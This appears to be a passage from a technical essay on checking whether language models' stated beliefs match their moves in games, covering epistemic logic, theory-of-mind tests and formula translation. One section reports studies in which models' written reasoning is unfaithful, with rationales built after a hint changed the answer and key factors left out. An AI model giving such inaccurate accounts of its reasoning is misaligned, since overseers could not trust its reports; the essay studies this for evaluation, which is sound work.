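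The same calculation applies to the study's most striking mismatch between belief and action. In the number game, models facing a level-9 opponent identified its level almost exactly, but in 64 of 80 trials they chose 70 instead of 50. Choosing 50 has the higher expected score only if the opponent picks 52 more than five times in six. The formula predicts that the opponent does so about 76% of the time, which gives 50 an expected score of 68.3, compared with 70 for choosing 70. A consistency test therefore has to compare the move with everything the model expects, including the opponent's errors.

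### Questions whose answers a logic computes

In theory-of-mind tests, a model answers questions about what someone in a story knows or believes. Dynamic epistemic logic can supply the correct answers because it computes how players' belief relations change when only some of them see an event.

Suppose a coin lies under a cup. C looks at it while P watches C but cannot see the coin. There are two states, heads and tails, and at first both players consider both possible. After looking, C considers only the actual state possible, while P still considers both possible. C knows which side is up in each state P considers possible, so P knows that C knows, although P does not know which side it is. A program can generate many such stories, with as many levels of nesting as the tester wants, and compute each answer without human judges.

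The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) lists MindGames, a test built on this logic, and ToM-LM, which passes the reasoning to an external symbolic program. *DEL-ToM* (2025) uses the logic to improve a model's reasoning while it answers. Scores from these projects would be for models that newer ones have since replaced.

A test built on the logic of knowledge can cover ignorance but not false beliefs. In the best-known false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), leading models often pass short tests of this kind but do worse than humans on harder ones.

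That paper also casts doubt on what the harder tests measure. Its method, PDDL-MIND, turns a story into a list of actions with exact preconditions and effects and uses an external program to track the results. With this method, scores improved substantially. If tracking events correctly is enough to solve a test, the test may measure careful reading more than reasoning about beliefs.

Logic-generated questions are open to the same objection. In the coin story, a language model only has to track who saw what. At n2, no event reveals what C is planning, so P has to work it out from the payoffs. A tester could describe in words the two-state model from the section on the belief operator and ask whether P believes that C expects h. A model checker would confirm that the answer is yes, but the description would already contain the beliefs that P is supposed to work out. The question also involves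 no move, so a correct answer does not show that the belief guides what the language model does.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model in P's role writes, "C gave up 3, so C must be planning f. I can then take 4 with g, so I play d." This text contains both beliefs in the precondition of η¹. It also gives the payoffs as the reason for the belief about C, and the formula cannot express that reason.

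*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the case for taking such text seriously. When people think out loud, their words often give some insight into their reasoning, and the steps feed into their later thinking. A model's written steps similarly feed into its later reasoning, and they are already sentences, so nobody has to decode them from a vector of numbers. Zhang and Sarkar found a close match between expected moves and actions, which adds some support.

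A match between belief and move is weaker evidence when one move is best under every belief. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* reports that models generally played better when they identified the opponent correctly, but that poor identification sometimes made no difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting is the best move against an opponent that moves at random, whether or not the model recognizes this.

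The main objection is that the text may not describe the process that produced the move. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give conflicting arguments for the same answer to logically opposed questions, change their answer because of a hint and construct a justification for the new answer, or write steps that contradict their conclusion. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that a model can appear faithful and still omit key factors from its reasoning, and that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model.

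The tester can edit the model's written reasoning to check whether it affects the move. Earlier researchers truncated Claude models' reasoning, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also edits reasoning text, in a grid world. At n2, the tester would replace "C must be planning f" with "C will probably play e" and let the model continue. If the model still plays d, the original sentence probably did not lead to that move. If it switches to c, the text does affect its move, though the model may also have had reasons it did not write down.

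*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that models' beliefs change as they reason, so a forecast from a separate conversation may differ from the one the model has when it moves. The tester can instead let the model reason once, copy the conversation, and ask one copy for the probability of f and the other for its move. Both answers then follow the same reasoning, and neither can affect the other.

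Written reasoning can thus count as evidence that the precondition of η¹ holds if the separate forecast agrees with it, the move changes when the text does, and both respond sensibly to new payoffs. Without those checks, it is the model's account of itself, much like the explanations human players gave after the marble games.

### From plain language to a formula

To test a policy such as "continue if you expect the other player to continue", someone has to write it as a formula. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models translate sentences into formulas of ATL and ATL∗, two logics for describing what players can achieve. Two experts wrote 1,100 sentences with matching formulas, and 218 of these pairs served as the test set.

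| Model | Error rate without examples in the prompt | Error rate with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-Coder 7B, untrained on the task | 70.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen-Coder 7B, trained on the task | 16.1% | 15.6% |

Even the best systems got about one formula in seven wrong. The rates are uncertain by about six percentage points because the test set is small. They also depend on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, which judged whether formulas that differed from the experts' versions meant the same thing. Human experts checked a sample of its judgments, weighted towards disputed cases, and agreed with about 82% of them.

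Some errors come from sentences with two readings. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" may mean that each rover can do so alone or that the rovers can do so together. Aruta and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it included both readings. They also connected their translator to a model checker, which rejects malformed formulas but cannot detect a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning.

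These logics have no belief operator, so the error rates do not cover strategy formulas like η¹. Belief adds ambiguities of its own. "If you don't think C will play e, play d" usually means that P thinks C will not play e, but a translator could attach the negation to the belief instead:

- Usual reading: [at2 ∧ B(P,n2)⟨d⁺⟩¬e ↦ d]
- Literal reading: [at2 ∧ ¬B(P,n2)⟨d⁺⟩e ↦ d]

| P's belief about C's next move | Usual reading leaves | Literal reading leaves |
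|---|---|---|
| C will not play e | dg, dh | dg, dh |
| C will play e | all four | all four |
| Undecided | all four | dg, dh |

The two formulas differ only for an undecided P, who must play d under the literal reading. In a game this small, the tester can compute such a table for any proposed translation and ask the person who wrote the policy whether each row matches what they meant.
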